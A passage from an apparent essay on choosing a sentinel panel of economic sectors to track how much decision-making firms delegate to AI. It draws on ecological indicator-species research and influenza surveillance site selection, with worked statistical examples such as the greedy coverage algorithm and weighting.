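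So even a sector that follows the common factor closely is a weak guide to one other sector. No panel, however large, could explain more than 25% of B's variation through the common factor, because the other 75% has nothing to do with F. The target population, though, is the whole economy, and that is easier to predict, since sector-specific causes partly cancel out in an average. The following figures assume an economy of 20 equally large sectors like B, with a panel made up of separate sectors like A:

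| Panel | What it predicts | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| One sector | One sector like B | 16% |
| Five sectors | One sector like B | 22% |
| One sector | The average of 20 sectors | 56% |
| Five sectors | The average of 20 sectors | 78% |

The last figure is probably too high. Designers would tend to pick sectors where delegation is likely to come early, and those sectors may share good digital records, few unions and little physical work. If a cause that affects only such sectors accounted for half of their sector-specific variation, the five-sector panel would explain 65% of the economy's variation instead of 78%. Adding more sectors of the same kind wouldn't help much.

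Estimating the loadings would also be hard. Analysts would have to compare changes, as here, because any two shares that rise steadily are strongly correlated even if their causes are unrelated. Three years would yield only 12 quarterly changes, and with so few, an observed correlation of 0.4 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.23 to 0.79, which includes zero.

Loadings can also change, as they did for lichens. If a new law required human review in sector B and firms complied, B's loading might fall from 0.5 to 0.1. Sector A would then explain less than 1% of B's variation, but a correlation calculated mostly from older data would take years to reflect the drop.

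### Choosing sentinels by mechanism

With so little data, designers would need a reason besides past correlation to expect one sector to be informative about the others. The nearest existing method is in *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021), which proposes choosing early warning signs from a map of causes. Its "canaries" are advances in AI research, not sectors that use AI.

The method starts from an event of concern and uses experts to identify the milestones on the way to it. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking machine learning researchers what their everyday methods can't do, rather than asking for milestones directly, because researchers know much more about those limitations. The organisers can then turn each limitation into a milestone. Next, the experts draw a causal graph of the milestones, in which an arrow from one to another means that progress on the first allows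 progress on the second. The canaries are milestones with many outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks that later progress can't get around.

To illustrate this, Cremer and Whittlestone looked for warning signs of AI that matches an average adult on the abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. They took the limitations from interviews with 25 experts, and identified three candidate canaries:

- representations that separate an input into abstract parts, which they thought might underpin grammar and mathematical reasoning;
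- flexible memory, which might allow a system to keep learning and to revise old interpretations;
- the ability to use concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

The experts supplied the limitations, but Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves and call the map far from definitive. They expect the most uncertainty for broad events like this one, and a general handover of decisions is at least as broad. They add that a newly discovered arrow could turn an ordinary milestone into a canary, that some canaries might leave little time to act, and that publishing such a map could speed up AI research by showing people what to work on. They suggest a low threshold for calling something a canary, because missing a transformative change seems worse to them than watching the wrong milestone. A low threshold is reasonable for a list of things to watch, but it gives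 no probability that a warning is right.

These graphs also differ from the mine in that the canary helps cause the later event, whereas a bird's collapse does nothing to the miner. Sectors could be connected either way. Banks and retailers might both delegate because AI models got cheaper, as in the common-factor model. Or retailers might delegate their ordering, and suppliers might then have to automate their replies to keep up. A rise in delegation among retailers would be a warning in both cases, but restricting it there would slow delegation in other sectors only if retailers were part of the cause.

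The experts consulted for a panel would include compliance officers, insurers, union representatives and people who run purchasing or claims departments. The organisers could ask each of them what currently stops their firm from letting AI decide. In a hypothetical graph of their answers, many arrows might start from insurers' willingness to cover mistakes made by AI. The panel would then need at least one sector where insurers are likely to start covering those mistakes early, and would give less weight to a sector where insurance had never been an obstacle. Cremer and Whittlestone want researchers to trial their method and track its predictions. The experts could make that possible by writing down which sectors they expect to move together, and why, before the first figures come in.

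## What ecologists learned from indicator species

Expert predictions about which sectors will move together could easily go untested, as similar assumptions did in conservation. For years, American land managers used a few birds and mammals to represent hundreds of other species. When ecologists later checked whether the other species followed the same trends, the results were mixed.

### Elk, hawks and 414 other species

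*Ecological Uses of Vertebrate Indicator Species* (Landres, Verner and Thomas, 1988) traces the use of vertebrates as indicators to 1898, when the zoologist C. Hart Merriam used them to mark out zones of similar climate. Regulations that followed the National Forest Management Act of 1976 later required each national forest to name "management indicator species". The U.S. Forest Service monitored these species to learn how logging and other management affected them and other species with similar habitat needs.

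A species could get onto the list because it was threatened, because people valued it (as hunters value elk), because it was sensitive to management, or because biologists thought it was informative about other species. Monitoring a few species was appealing because counting all of them was impractical. Landres and colleagues cite a proposal to manage 414 species of forest vertebrates by managing for elk and three species of hawk.

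Planning procedures from 1982 had guided every existing forest plan when a new rule came out in 2012, according to the U.S. Forest Service's *2012 planning rule faqs*. The new rule replaced management indicator species with "focal species" and narrowed what monitoring them was meant to show. The U.S. Forest Service's *Focal species National Forest Planning rule April 09 2012* (2012) states that monitoring focal species is not intended to provide information about the persistence of any individual species. A woodpecker count could still be evidence about the condition of old forest, but no longer about whether a particular owl species would survive there.

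### The critique of 1988

Verner and Thomas, who wrote the 1988 critique with Landres, worked for the Forest Service. All three largely accepted using organisms to detect pollution, as with lichens and sulphur dioxide, because the cause is usually known. Even there, they thought measuring the pollutant directly would often be cheaper and more accurate. They mainly criticized using one vertebrate species to track the population trends of others and using a few vertebrate species to judge a whole habitat.

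They objected that the agencies' procedures for choosing a species were too loose. Guidelines from the US Fish and Wildlife Service allowed the selection to be "arbitrary or according to some ranking scheme", and suggested ranking species partly by how much habitat data already existed. That saves money, but it favours a well-studied species that barely responds to change over a little-studied one that responds strongly.

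Agencies also mixed up their criteria. The same guidelines recommended including species of high public interest, on the grounds that many of them also serve as ecological indicators. Elk are popular, but hunters and wildlife managers largely determine their numbers, so a change in the population may reflect only hunting policy. One draft forest plan proposed the raccoon as an indicator of riverbank habitat. Raccoons thrive on human rubbish and live in many habitats, so they could do well while the riverbank deteriorated.

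Landres and colleagues' most important argument was that there is little reason to expect one species' trend to follow another's. Agencies had relied on guilds, groups of species that use the same kind of resource in a similar way, such as birds that pick insects off bark. The agencies assumed that if logging harmed one member of a guild, it would harm the rest. But two birds that eat the same insects may nest in different places. Disease may limit one population, while bad weather on a migration route limits the other. The two species may also compete, so one can increase because the other declines.

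Field evidence supported this argument. Researchers in north-eastern Oregon compared the densities of 19 bird species from five guilds in managed forest and undisturbed old growth. In four of the guilds, some species were more common in the managed forest and others less common. Only the two species in the fifth guild changed in parallel.

Judging a whole habitat from one species is harder still. A dense population doesn't always mean good habitat, because density also depends on predators, winter conditions and which animals breed. Formulas that combine several habitat measurements into one score can rate two very different places the same. And if managers look after a forest for the indicator species, they may neglect what other species need. Landres and colleagues warned that this could cause the loss of species assumed to be safe.

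An indicator that works in one place may also fail in another, because the vegetation, the competitors and even the animals' genes differ. Monitoring an indicator can be expensive. Verner had calculated that detecting a 10% change between years in the number of pileated woodpeckers, with 95% confidence, would cost more than a million dollars a year.

### Treating an indicator as an estimator

Landres and colleagues expected agencies to keep using indicators because regulations required it, so they made eight recommendations. Agencies should state the goal of an assessment and how they will know when they have met it, and should use indicators only when direct measurement is impossible. They should choose species by explicit criteria and include every species that meets them. They should identify their subjective judgements. They should also submit the design to outside review, which only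 13 of 172 rare-plant monitoring programmes had done. In the longer run, researchers should develop a broader monitoring strategy that accounts for natural variation and the whole landscape.

The remaining recommendation, and the most useful for a panel, is to know the indicator's biology in detail and to treat the indicator as a formal statistical estimator. An estimator is a rule for calculating an unknown quantity from data, and statisticians judge it by how close it comes on average and how widely its errors scatter. On this view, the claim that the woodpecker is a good indicator would be usable only if it specified how much the other species decline, on average, when woodpeckers decline by 10%, and how far off that estimate tends to be.

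Suppose analysts audit a sentinel panel of firms and a random sample of other firms for several years. They find that when the share of decisions delegated to AI rises by one percentage point in the panel, it rises by an average of 0.4 points elsewhere, and that the errors in this prediction have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the panel's share then rises by 10 points, the best estimate for other firms is a rise of 4 points, with a 95% range from about −2 to 10. Assuming normally distributed errors, there is a 91% chance that delegation elsewhere has risen. Without the audits of other firms, the analysts would know only that the panel's share had risen by 10 points.

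### Five jobs for a surrogate species

A decade later, Caro and O'Doherty (1999) found in *On the Use of Surrogate Species in Conservation Biology* that conservationists were still using terms such as "indicator", "umbrella" and "flagship" loosely and even interchangeably. The paper distinguishes five kinds of surrogate, a species or group that stands in for something else, and compares the traits each role requires.

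| Surrogate | Job | Best body size | Must it be sensitive to human disturbance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health indicator | Detect pollution or habitat damage | Small | Yes |
| Population indicator | Follow the numbers of other species | Irrelevant | Yes |
| Biodiversity indicator | Locate places with many species | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Umbrella species | Set the size and type of area to protect | Large | Not necessarily |
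| Flagship species | Attract public support | Large | Yes, though often because people choose it after it has declined |

Caro and O'Doherty compared 18 such criteria and found none with the same requirement for all five jobs. A species that does one job well will therefore usually do another badly. Managers had used the common loon, a diving bird, as an indicator of both habitat quality and the population trends of other species. The loon is a weak sign of habitat quality because it migrates and its responses to its surroundings vary. It also breeds too slowly to reflect population changes in smaller birds. Caro and O'Doherty thought it might still make a good flagship for lakes.

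They also pointed out that a guild's total population can stay the same when one species tolerates a disturbance and multiplies while the others decline. A panel's average could hide a change in the same way, for example if hospitals took decisions back from AI while retailers handed more over.

### Specificity times fidelity

In 1997, Dufrêne and Legendre proposed choosing indicator species with the indicator value index, which measures how well a species indicates a particular type of site. The index is the product of specificity and fidelity, so a good indicator must score well on both. Specificity is the species' average abundance in that type of site, divided by the sum of its average abundances across all types. Fidelity is the share of sites of that type where the species occurs.

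Suppose that ecologists survey five sites in each of three forest types and count three hypothetical beetles:

| Beetle | Average count per site (primary, secondary, plantation) | Primary sites occupied | Specificity to primary forest | Fidelity | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 2, 0 | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 64% |
| B | 10, 10, 10 | 5 of 5 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 33% |
| C | 1, 0, 0 | 1 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 20% |

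Beetle A is the best marker of primary forest, even though it sometimes turns up in secondary forest. Beetle B is in every primary site, but it is everywhere else too. Beetle C lives only in primary forest, but a surveyor usually won't find it there.

A species can score high by luck, so the method includes a test that shuffles the sites among the forest types many times and recalculates the index each time. A species found at all five primary sites and nowhere else scores 100%. Shuffling the 15 sites would put those five together in one forest type about once in 1,000 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

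Gardner, Barlow and colleagues (2008), in *The cost-effectiveness of biodiversity surveys in tropical forests*, used the index to compare 14 groups of animals and plants in the Brazilian Amazon. They sampled five sites each in primary forest, secondary forest and eucalyptus plantation, and calculated the share of each group's species that were significant markers of a forest type. Birds and dung beetles did best and were also fairly cheap to survey. Sampling primary forest to the same standard of completeness cost about $200 for dung beetles and $13,000 for fruit flies, which experts often had to dissect to identify. Across the 14 groups, the cheaper ones tended to be better markers, so choosing indicators partly for convenience would have done little harm here.

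For a panel, the "species" could be business practices and the "habitats" could be firms that auditors had already classified as high or low in delegation. Letting AI issue refunds by itself might score well as an indicator if most high-delegation firms did it and few others did. Analysts could then use it to classify a new firm quickly. It would not show that a rise in delegation among retailers meant a rise among hospitals, because a practice that marks a firm's level of delegation does not necessarily track changes in other firms.

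### Tests of whether groups change together

Gardner and colleagues separately tested how well each group tracked the others, by correlating changes in its mix of species across the sites with changes in every other group's. Butterflies had the highest average correlation, 0.57, which corresponds to explaining about a third of the variation, but no group was clearly best. The groups that were best at marking forest types were not significantly better at tracking other groups.

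An earlier test in Cameroon was more discouraging. In 1998, John Lawton and co-authors published counts of species in eight animal groups across forest with different degrees of disturbance. *Biodiversity Indicator Groups of Tropical Land-Use Systems* (Schulze, Waltert and colleagues, 2004) reports that the average correlation between the groups' species counts was only 0.33. A quarter of the correlations were negative, meaning that places with more species in one group tended to have fewer in the other. Lawton and co-authors concluded that using popular groups such as birds and butterflies to represent the rest would be highly misleading.

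Schulze and colleagues repeated the exercise on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi. They chose four sites in each of five habitats, from near-primary forest to maize fields, and surveyed trees, understory plants, birds, butterflies and dung beetles, though not every group at every site. The average correlation was 0.69, so one group explained about 48% of the variation in another. Some pairs were much more closely correlated. The number of tree species, for example, explained 88% of the variation in fruit- and nectar-feeding birds, which plausibly depend on the trees for food. But the correlation between understory plants and dung beetles was only 0.18, and for most pairs, a prediction of one group from the other at a single site would have been badly wrong.

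The two studies differed in ways that may explain the gap. The Cameroon survey included animals confined to the soil and the upper canopy, which may experience disturbance differently from butterflies. The Sulawesi survey had two to three times as many sites, but it did not count trees, birds or dung beetles in old secondary forest. The Cameroon survey covered a lot of that habitat and found that several groups had more species there than in near-primary forest. Leaving out a habitat where groups respond differently tends to raise the correlations, because the remaining sites mostly contrast nearly intact forest with heavily altered land. For a similar reason, a panel tested only during a period of very rapid delegation would probably look more reliable than it would be in an ordinary year.

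A later reanalysis also changed the conclusion for Cameroon. In *Consistency of effects of tropical-forest disturbance on species composition and richness*, Stork, Srivastava and colleagues (2017) used most of the original data but compared which species were present instead of how many. By that measure, the groups' responses to disturbance largely agreed. In butterflies, canopy beetles and litter ants, disturbance mainly replaced some species with others, which a count of species can miss.

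Stork and colleagues also split disturbance into four components: time since the disturbance, tree cover, soil compaction and the degree of tree removal. Changes in butterflies, litter ants and nematodes correlated with tree cover. Canopy beetles correlated most strongly with time since disturbance, and termites with soil damage. So butterflies could be a good guide to how litter ants respond to canopy thinning by loggers, but a poor one to how termites respond when heavy machinery compacts the ground.

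The same could happen with AI delegation. A retailer might let AI choose its suppliers while returning an equal number of small refund decisions to staff. Its share of delegated decisions would stay the same, although AI now made much more important ones. If hospitals did the same with scheduling and billing, the two sectors' shares could look unrelated even though both were handing over their larger decisions. A panel would need to record which types of decision firms delegate as well as the overall share. It would also need to separate the causes of any change, because cheaper models and a change in liability law may affect different sectors.

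### What the defenders proposed

In *Indicators for Monitoring Biodiversity*, Noss (1990) accepted the recent criticisms of indicator species. He wrote that these species had often revealed little about overall trends, and that one thriving species may even have misled people into thinking all was well. He saw this as a reason not to rely on a few species alone. He listed seven properties of an ideal indicator, including early sensitivity, wide distribution, low cost and the ability to distinguish human damage from natural cycles. Because no single indicator has all seven, he recommended using a complementary set that covers genes, populations, ecosystems and whole landscapes. He also recommended testing how each indicator relates to what it represents.

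Carignan and Villard (2002), in *Selecting Indicator Species to Monitor Ecological Integrity*, also thought indicator species could be useful if a programme included many species with different ways of life, chose them mainly using good quantitative data on the region, and interpreted their trends cautiously. Caro and O'Doherty said researchers should run a pilot study to check that a surrogate works before they depend on it.

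These replies are reasonable, but a programme with many species, regional data and a pilot study is no longer a shortcut, which was much of the original appeal. Lindenmayer and Likens (2011), in *Direct Measurement Versus Surrogate Indicator Species for Evaluating Environmental Change*, ask whether researchers would do better without the surrogate. In direct measurement, researchers choose what they care about, measure it and make no claim about anything else. They still have to ignore most of the ecosystem and can choose the wrong thing to measure.

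Anyone who uses a surrogate must do the same work as for direct measurement, and must also establish where, when and for which other species the relationship holds and find the ecological mechanism behind it. Lindenmayer and Likens found that very few studies had rigorously done either of these additional tasks, despite the method's wide use. They suggest that attempting them may sometimes show that direct measurement is better.

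### How far the criticisms apply to sectors

The criticisms of how agencies chose species apply almost unchanged to a panel of sectors. Its designers would be tempted to include banks because banks keep detailed records, much as wildlife agencies favoured species with plenty of data. Banking could also resemble elk, if its figures depended more on supervisors' rules about AI than on anything it shared with construction. One set of sectors, like the loon, probably couldn't serve every purpose at once.

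The guild argument applies too. A bank and an electricity company may delegate customer service at different times, even though the work is similar, because one may face a strict regulator and the other a strong union. Sectors can even move in opposite directions for an administrative reason, as when a bank outsources its complaints department to a contractor that uses AI. Delegation would then fall in banking and rise in business services without any overall change in who decides complaints.

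Transferring indicators between places is also a problem. A relationship between retail and logistics in the United States might not hold in Germany. If a subsidiary's head office abroad chooses all its software, changes in the subsidiary may have little to do with local conditions, as with a migratory bird.

A panel's cost depends on how it gets its data. Suppose 10% of decisions are delegated and analysts want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 11% at the usual 5% significance level. They would need to check about 15,000 independently sampled decisions each year, and more if the decisions came in clusters from the same firms. Interviewing someone about each decision would be very expensive, but using software logs would be cheap if they were good enough. That would give a panel an advantage over ecologists, who have no such logs of woodpeckers' movements.

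A panel's greater advantage is that it can measure the same thing in the sentinel and the target population. A delegated payment in a shop and one in a hospital can meet the same case definition, whereas counting stoneflies does not measure how many trout there are. Analysts could therefore check the panel at any time by auditing some sectors outside it. Shared AI suppliers may also make sectors change together more than species do, though analysts would have to test this.

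If auditors can measure delegation in any sector, they could also measure it in a random sample of firms from the whole economy, without using a surrogate. That would probably be the better way to estimate the national level. A panel of selected sectors would be worth adding only if it gave earlier warning, or if thorough audits were too expensive to repeat widely. A pilot could test whether a panel gives earlier warning by measuring 12 sectors for several years and checking whether changes in five of them predicted later changes in the other seven better than those seven sectors' own past trends did. The designers would have to name the five before seeing the data, because there are 792 ways to choose five sectors from 12, and some combination would almost certainly appear to work by chance.

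## Choosing the sites: representativeness and coverage in influenza networks

The designers need a way to choose the five sectors they name in advance. Influenza networks have the same problem with clinics and hospitals, and many take whichever ones volunteer. Fairchild, Polgreen and colleagues (2013), in *How many suffice?*, describe many American influenza systems as "networks of convenience". But health agencies do have written criteria for choosing sites, and researchers have used past epidemics to test whether an algorithm would have chosen better ones.

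### What makes a good site

WHO puts feasibility and representativeness first. A feasible site has staff and managers who want to take part, can store and ship specimens, reports its data reliably and has long-term funding. The 2012 interim version of the standards treated stability as a separate criterion.

A representative site's patients resemble the wider population. WHO therefore prefers general clinics and community hospitals to diabetes clinics or specialist referral hospitals, and asks networks to consider age, income, climate, and the balance of urban and rural areas. To estimate a rate, a network must also know how many people would come to each site if they fell ill.

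WHO says there is no ideal number of sites and advises countries to start with one or a few, adding more only if those work well, because a little good data is more useful than a lot of poor data. The range of 1–5% of physicians in ECDC's *Sentinel surveillance* describes European practice and isn't a target. *Optimizing Provider Recruitment for Influenza Surveillance Networks* (Scarpino, Dimitrov and Meyers, 2012) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advises each state to recruit one regularly reporting provider per 250,000 residents, and at least ten in all. Iowa, with about three million people, would need 12, but the rule doesn't specify where they should be.

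Each site must also choose which patients to test. Doctors left to decide for themselves tend to pick young children, the elderly and people with chronic conditions. Testing the first two cases of the day is also biased, because different people seek care at different times. WHO regards testing every fifth or tenth eligible patient as close to random sampling. Auditors at a firm on a sector panel could similarly examine every 500th decision instead of letting a manager choose which ones to show them.

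### From 2,165 hospitals to six

Indonesia applied WHO's criteria when it set up a new system for severe respiratory infections in 2013. It had just closed two older sentinel systems, in which some sites reported very little. Susilarini, Sitorus and colleagues (2014), in *Application of WHO's guideline for the selection of sentinel sites*, describe how the health ministry and its partners chose the new sites:

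| Rule | Hospitals left |
|---|---|
| All public and private hospitals | 2,165 |
| Public hospitals that had taken part in the older systems | 50 |
| At least half of the expected reports sent, and at least half on time | 20 |
| Best performers in each of five regions | 8 |
| Managers willing to take part | 6 |

The budget largely determined the final number of sites. One site cost about $40,000 a year, including $8,700 for handling and testing specimens and $10,100 for monitoring visits by national staff. The money expected over the next three years would pay for six sites.

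Teams spent four to six hours at each of the eight shortlisted hospitals and worked through 21 questions on topics from refrigerators to patients' incomes. All eight had the necessary staff and basic equipment. The teams dropped two hospitals, in South and West Kalimantan, whose managers were unwilling to take part because they found the work difficult to coordinate internally. They also asked the chosen hospitals for a formal letter of commitment, since managers might have exaggerated their enthusiasm to please the visitors.

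The ministry decided against having a site in every province. This seems sensible, because neighbouring provinces with similar populations would have supplied more cases without adding much information about regional differences. However, the regional balance was weaker than the rules suggest. The teams had planned to visit at most two hospitals per region, but four of the eight they visited were in the central region. The south and the east each had only one hospital among the last 20, so there was no choice in those regions. Nobody had studied whether influenza follows different patterns in different parts of Indonesia, so it was unclear how well six hospitals could represent the country.

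The largest cut, from 2,165 hospitals to 50, removed 98% of the candidates for reasons unrelated to representativeness. This may do limited harm in influenza surveillance, because a hospital's record-keeping has little effect on who catches influenza. Shortlisting firms with good records would be riskier for a panel on AI delegation, because such firms probably delegate more than the average firm.

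### Covering as many people as possible

If the sites should cover as much of the population as possible, an algorithm can choose them. Polgreen, Chen and colleagues used a maximal coverage model in *Optimizing influenza sentinel surveillance at the state level* (2009). The model picks a given number of sites so that as many people as possible live near at least one. For Iowa, it picked from 143 candidate sites, and "near" meant within 20 miles.

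The best single site covered 15% of the population, and adding a second raised this to 25%. Later sites added less and less. Iowa's 22 existing sites, all volunteers, covered 56%. Ten sites chosen by the model covered as much, and 22 covered more than 75%, nearly 600,000 more people than the existing sites.

People who live near a sentinel clinic may not go there when they are sick, so Fairchild and colleagues tested the method on cases of illness. They used two million Iowa records from eight influenza seasons of Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people with low incomes. For each case, they simulated the chance that the patient would visit a sentinel site, based on its distance and how many patients it attracted. The state's 19 volunteer sites in 2007 caught 24.2% of cases. Nineteen sites chosen for coverage did modestly better, catching 28.5%, and 19 chosen at random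 caught 13.7% on average.

Two well-placed sites were enough to follow the timing of the season. Their weekly counts had a correlation of 0.9 with the statewide curve, compared with 0.98 for all 19 volunteers. This probably worked because influenza rises and falls at about the same time throughout Iowa. Two sectors would work as well for tracking AI delegation only if delegation also rose and fell at about the same time across sectors.

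The method needs only population data, so countries with poor health records can use it. However, it tends to leave thinly populated areas uncovered. It also doesn't account for differences among people, so a network could reach 75% of the population while missing most people in one age group or occupation.

### The greedy algorithm and its guarantee

There are more than 10²⁵ ways to choose 22 sites from 143, far too many to check. Researchers therefore often use a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the site that covers the most people not yet covered.

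A hypothetical panel shows how this can go wrong. Suppose its designers want to include six conditions that might affect how quickly firms delegate: (1) many small firms, (2) thin profit margins, (3) shift work, (4) sensitive personal data, (5) temporary work sites and (6) decisions that a licensed professional must sign. They can afford two of these three sectors:

| Sector | Conditions covered |
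|---|---|
| Retail | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Construction | 1, 2, 5 |
| Hospitals | 3, 4, 6 |

The greedy algorithm starts with retail, which covers four conditions. Either of the other sectors then adds only one, for a total of five. The best pair is construction and hospitals, which cover all six, but the algorithm can't find it because it never replaces its first choice.

Such losses have a limit. For maximal coverage, the greedy algorithm always achieves at least 1 − 1/*e* of the best possible score, or about 63%, where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718. The guarantee holds for any score that starts at zero, never falls when a site joins and has diminishing returns. Mathematicians call this last property submodularity. It means that a site adds at least as much to a small network as it would to a larger network containing the small one. If *f* is the score and *A* is a network contained in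 *B*, then for any site *s* outside *B*:

*f*(*A* with *s*) − *f*(*A*) ≥ *f*(*B* with *s*) − *f*(*B*)

Coverage meets this condition because the larger network already covers everyone the smaller one does, so a new site can't add more people to the larger network than to the smaller one.

To prove this, suppose the best possible network has *k* sites. Adding all *k* to the current network would close the gap between the current score and the best score. With diminishing returns, at least one of them would close at least 1/*k* of the gap by itself, and the greedy algorithm picks a site at least that good. After *k* picks, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ of the best score, which is always below 1/*e*, or about 37%. With two picks, the guarantee is 75% of the best score, and the hypothetical panel did better, with five conditions out of six.

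The algorithm also ranks the sites, with the most valuable first. Fairchild and colleagues suggest using this ranking to decide which reluctant clinics are most worth paying to take part. Indonesia's teams could have used such a ranking to judge how much they lost when the two Kalimantan hospitals declined.

### Choosing sites that predict the total

Scarpino, Dimitrov and Meyers doubted the assumption in maximal coverage that every additional person covered is equally informative. They chose sites by how well the sites' combined reports predicted influenza-related hospitalizations across Texas. They measured this with R², the share of the weekly variation in hospitalizations that the reports explain.

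Texas had 205 volunteer providers in the 2009–10 season, and about half of them reported in most weeks. Scarpino and colleagues had hospital records from 2001 to 2008 but no provider reports from most of the state, so they simulated one provider in each ZIP code, with gaps and errors like those of real volunteers. They then used a greedy algorithm to add providers to a network one at a time. The resulting network followed hospitalizations more closely than a simulation of the real 2008 network did, even with far fewer providers, and more closely than a network of the same size chosen for coverage.

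Only two of the first ten providers selected were in major population centres. Influenza activity in San Antonio, Austin and Dallas rises and falls together, so once a network has a provider in one of these cities, a provider in a smaller town adds more information than one in another of the three. Similarly, adding a building firm to a panel that already includes a bank could provide more information than adding a second bank, even if the second bank makes far more decisions.

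Scarpino and colleagues tested their method on new data by choosing networks with data from 2001 to 2007 and then predicting hospitalizations in 2008. Their small and medium-sized networks nearly always predicted better than the alternatives. Beyond about 100 providers, however, adding more made the predictions worse, because the model had only 222 weeks of data and had begun to fit noise. At the same ratio of data points to sites, three years of quarterly figures on delegation, or 12 data points, would support only about five sectors.

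Scarpino and colleagues also rely on the greedy guarantee, but R² doesn't always have diminishing returns. Suppose one clinic reports influenza and colds together, while another reports only colds. If the two illnesses vary equally and independently, the first clinic explains 50% of the variation in influenza and the second explains none. Together they explain all of it, because analysts can subtract the colds. The second clinic's contribution therefore rises from zero to 50 percentage points when the network already contains the first. A greedy algorithm can overlook such pairs. This weakens the guarantee for the Texas network but not the evidence from 2008.

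### Slowing the growth of uncertainty

Pei, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing respiratory virus surveillance networks using uncertainty propagation*, selected states instead of clinics, with the aim of improving forecasts everywhere, including in states without surveillance. They used a model in which commuters carry infections between 35 US states. Each week, reports from the observed states reduce the uncertainty about how many people are infected or susceptible. The uncertainty then grows again as the epidemic develops. Pei and colleagues describe one such round as:

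**x** → **MPx**

Here **x** lists the uncertainty for each state, and the matrices **P** and **M** represent the reduction in uncertainty due to surveillance and the growth that follows. From **P** and **M** they calculated the fastest rate at which errors could grow, then searched for the set of states that minimized the average of this rate.

Pei and colleagues tested the method on nine influenza seasons, using health data from the US armed forces. In most cases, the chosen states gave better one-week forecasts than states picked for their population or number of commuters. They didn't compare their choice with an existing network, so the size of any practical gain is unclear. Their score lacks diminishing returns, so the greedy algorithm has no performance guarantee, although it found equally good networks of up to 14 states.

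They also found a simple rule to use instead in places without enough data, which is to choose states with large populations relative to their neighbours'. Washington ranks 11th of the 35 by population but third by this measure. The rule works partly because it avoids choosing several places from one cluster. In simulated epidemics across 3,108 counties, it produced better forecasts than the other simple rules. Monitoring more than 10% of counties improved the forecasts little.

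### Predictions for poorer areas

A network can predict a state's total well and still predict poorly for some of its residents. In *Socioeconomic bias in influenza surveillance*, Scarpino, Scott and colleagues (2020) divided 305 ZIP codes around Dallas and Fort Worth into four groups by poverty rate. They used several data sources to predict each group's influenza hospitalizations a week ahead between 2007 and 2012.

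With only the volunteer providers' reports, the typical error was 1.69 hospitalizations per million residents in the least poor group and 5.12 in the poorest. Adding emergency department records and Google searches reduced the errors to 1.44 and 2.64. In a second test, which left out one week at a time, the same combination still had errors of 1.39 and 4.03.

Influenza was more synchronised among the poorest ZIP codes than among the richer ones, so a less regular course of the disease in poor areas doesn't seem to explain the gap. Adding the model's predictions for the three better-off groups as inputs didn't improve its predictions for the poorest. Scarpino and colleagues suspect that poorer people are less likely to visit the volunteer clinics or search the internet about their symptoms, but they lacked the individual records to check this.

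Higher hospitalization rates may explain part of the gap. Rates were two to three times as high in the poorest areas, and errors per resident tend to be larger when there are more hospitalizations to predict. Scarpino and colleagues found in simulations that higher rates made prediction more precise, but they measured precision as the share of variation explained, not as error per resident. The bias is still plausible, though the threefold difference may exaggerate it.

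A panel could similarly miss small employers. A bakery, for example, might let its ordering software choose suppliers without logging the choices, while every firm on the panel has a compliance department.

### What weights can and can't repair

If a panel has too many firms of one type, analysts can give those firms less weight. In a hypothetical panel of 100 firms, 90 are large and delegate 30% of their decisions, while ten are small and delegate 5%. The simple average is 27.5%. If large and small firms each make half of the economy's decisions, the two groups should get equal weight, which lowers the average to 17.5%.

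The correction makes the estimate less precise. Each small firm now counts nine times as much as a large one, so the result depends heavily on the ten small firms. The panel is about as precise as 36 equally weighted firms, by the usual approximation of dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares.

Weighting also assumes that the small firms on the panel resemble other small firms. If only small firms with careful managers agree to take part, giving them more weight won't make them typical. Selecting for willing managers, as Indonesia did in its last step, could cause this problem in a panel of firms.

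As in the French network, weighting can't make up for a type of site that is missing from the panel entirely. Suppose large firms, small firms and public bodies make 40%, 40% and 20% of the economy's decisions, and the panel includes no public bodies. The firms' delegated decisions account for 14% of all decisions. Public bodies could add between 0 and 20 percentage points, so the national figure lies between 14% and 34%. Analysts who reported 17.5%, the rate among firms, would be assuming, perhaps without noticing, that public bodies delegate at the same rate. Auditing even a few public bodies would narrow the range more than adding hundreds of retailers to the panel.

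### Bellwether districts

Another way to choose sites is by their track record. American journalists have long visited "bellwether" counties, which have voted for the winner in one presidential election after another. Suppose there are 3,000 counties and each has a 70% chance of backing the winner, independently of the others and of its own past results. After ten elections, about 85 counties will have perfect records. In the eleventh, each of them will still have a 70% chance of backing the winner, the same as every other county.

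Edward Tufte, a political scientist, and Richard Sun examined election results in *Are There Bellwether Electoral Districts?* (1975). They concluded that counties' past success at predicting elections was of little use for identifying which ones would predict later elections.

The Texas network also relied on past performance, but it had two kinds of support that a county's perfect record lacks. Local influenza is part of the statewide epidemic, which gave a reason to expect the sites to keep predicting it, and the network passed a test on a year that wasn't used to select the sites.

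If designers of a sector panel choose sectors that were early to take up previous technologies, they may be relying on coincidence. Suppose they compare 20 sectors across three technologies and find one that was among the first five each time. If the order were completely random, there would still be a 29% chance of finding at least one such sector. The record would be more convincing if the designers could explain what made the sector early each time and why the same cause should apply to AI delegation.

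### Sensitive sectors and typical ones

The algorithms differ in what they would require of a sector panel:

| Method | Requirement for a panel |
|---|---|
| Maximal coverage | A list of the conditions found in each sector |
| Best prediction of the total | Several years of delegation figures for the panel and the whole economy |
| Slowest growth of uncertainty | A tested model of how delegation spreads between sectors |

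Designers could compile the list now, but the figures, which the model would also need, would take years to collect. A first panel would therefore probably have to use maximal coverage, and designers could revise it once they had enough data to test its predictions.

The choice of sites would also depend on the panel's purpose, as it does for influenza. Scarpino and colleagues' 2012 paper cites a Beijing study suggesting that large hospitals were best for following seasonal influenza, while smaller provincial hospitals were more useful for monitoring the H5N1 bird flu virus.

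Early detection and level estimation can conflict sharply, as in a hypothetical economy of 20 equally large sectors. Over a year, the share of decisions delegated to AI rises from 10% to 30% in three sensitive sectors and from 2% to 3% in the 17 typical sectors. The national share rises from 3.2% to about 7%.

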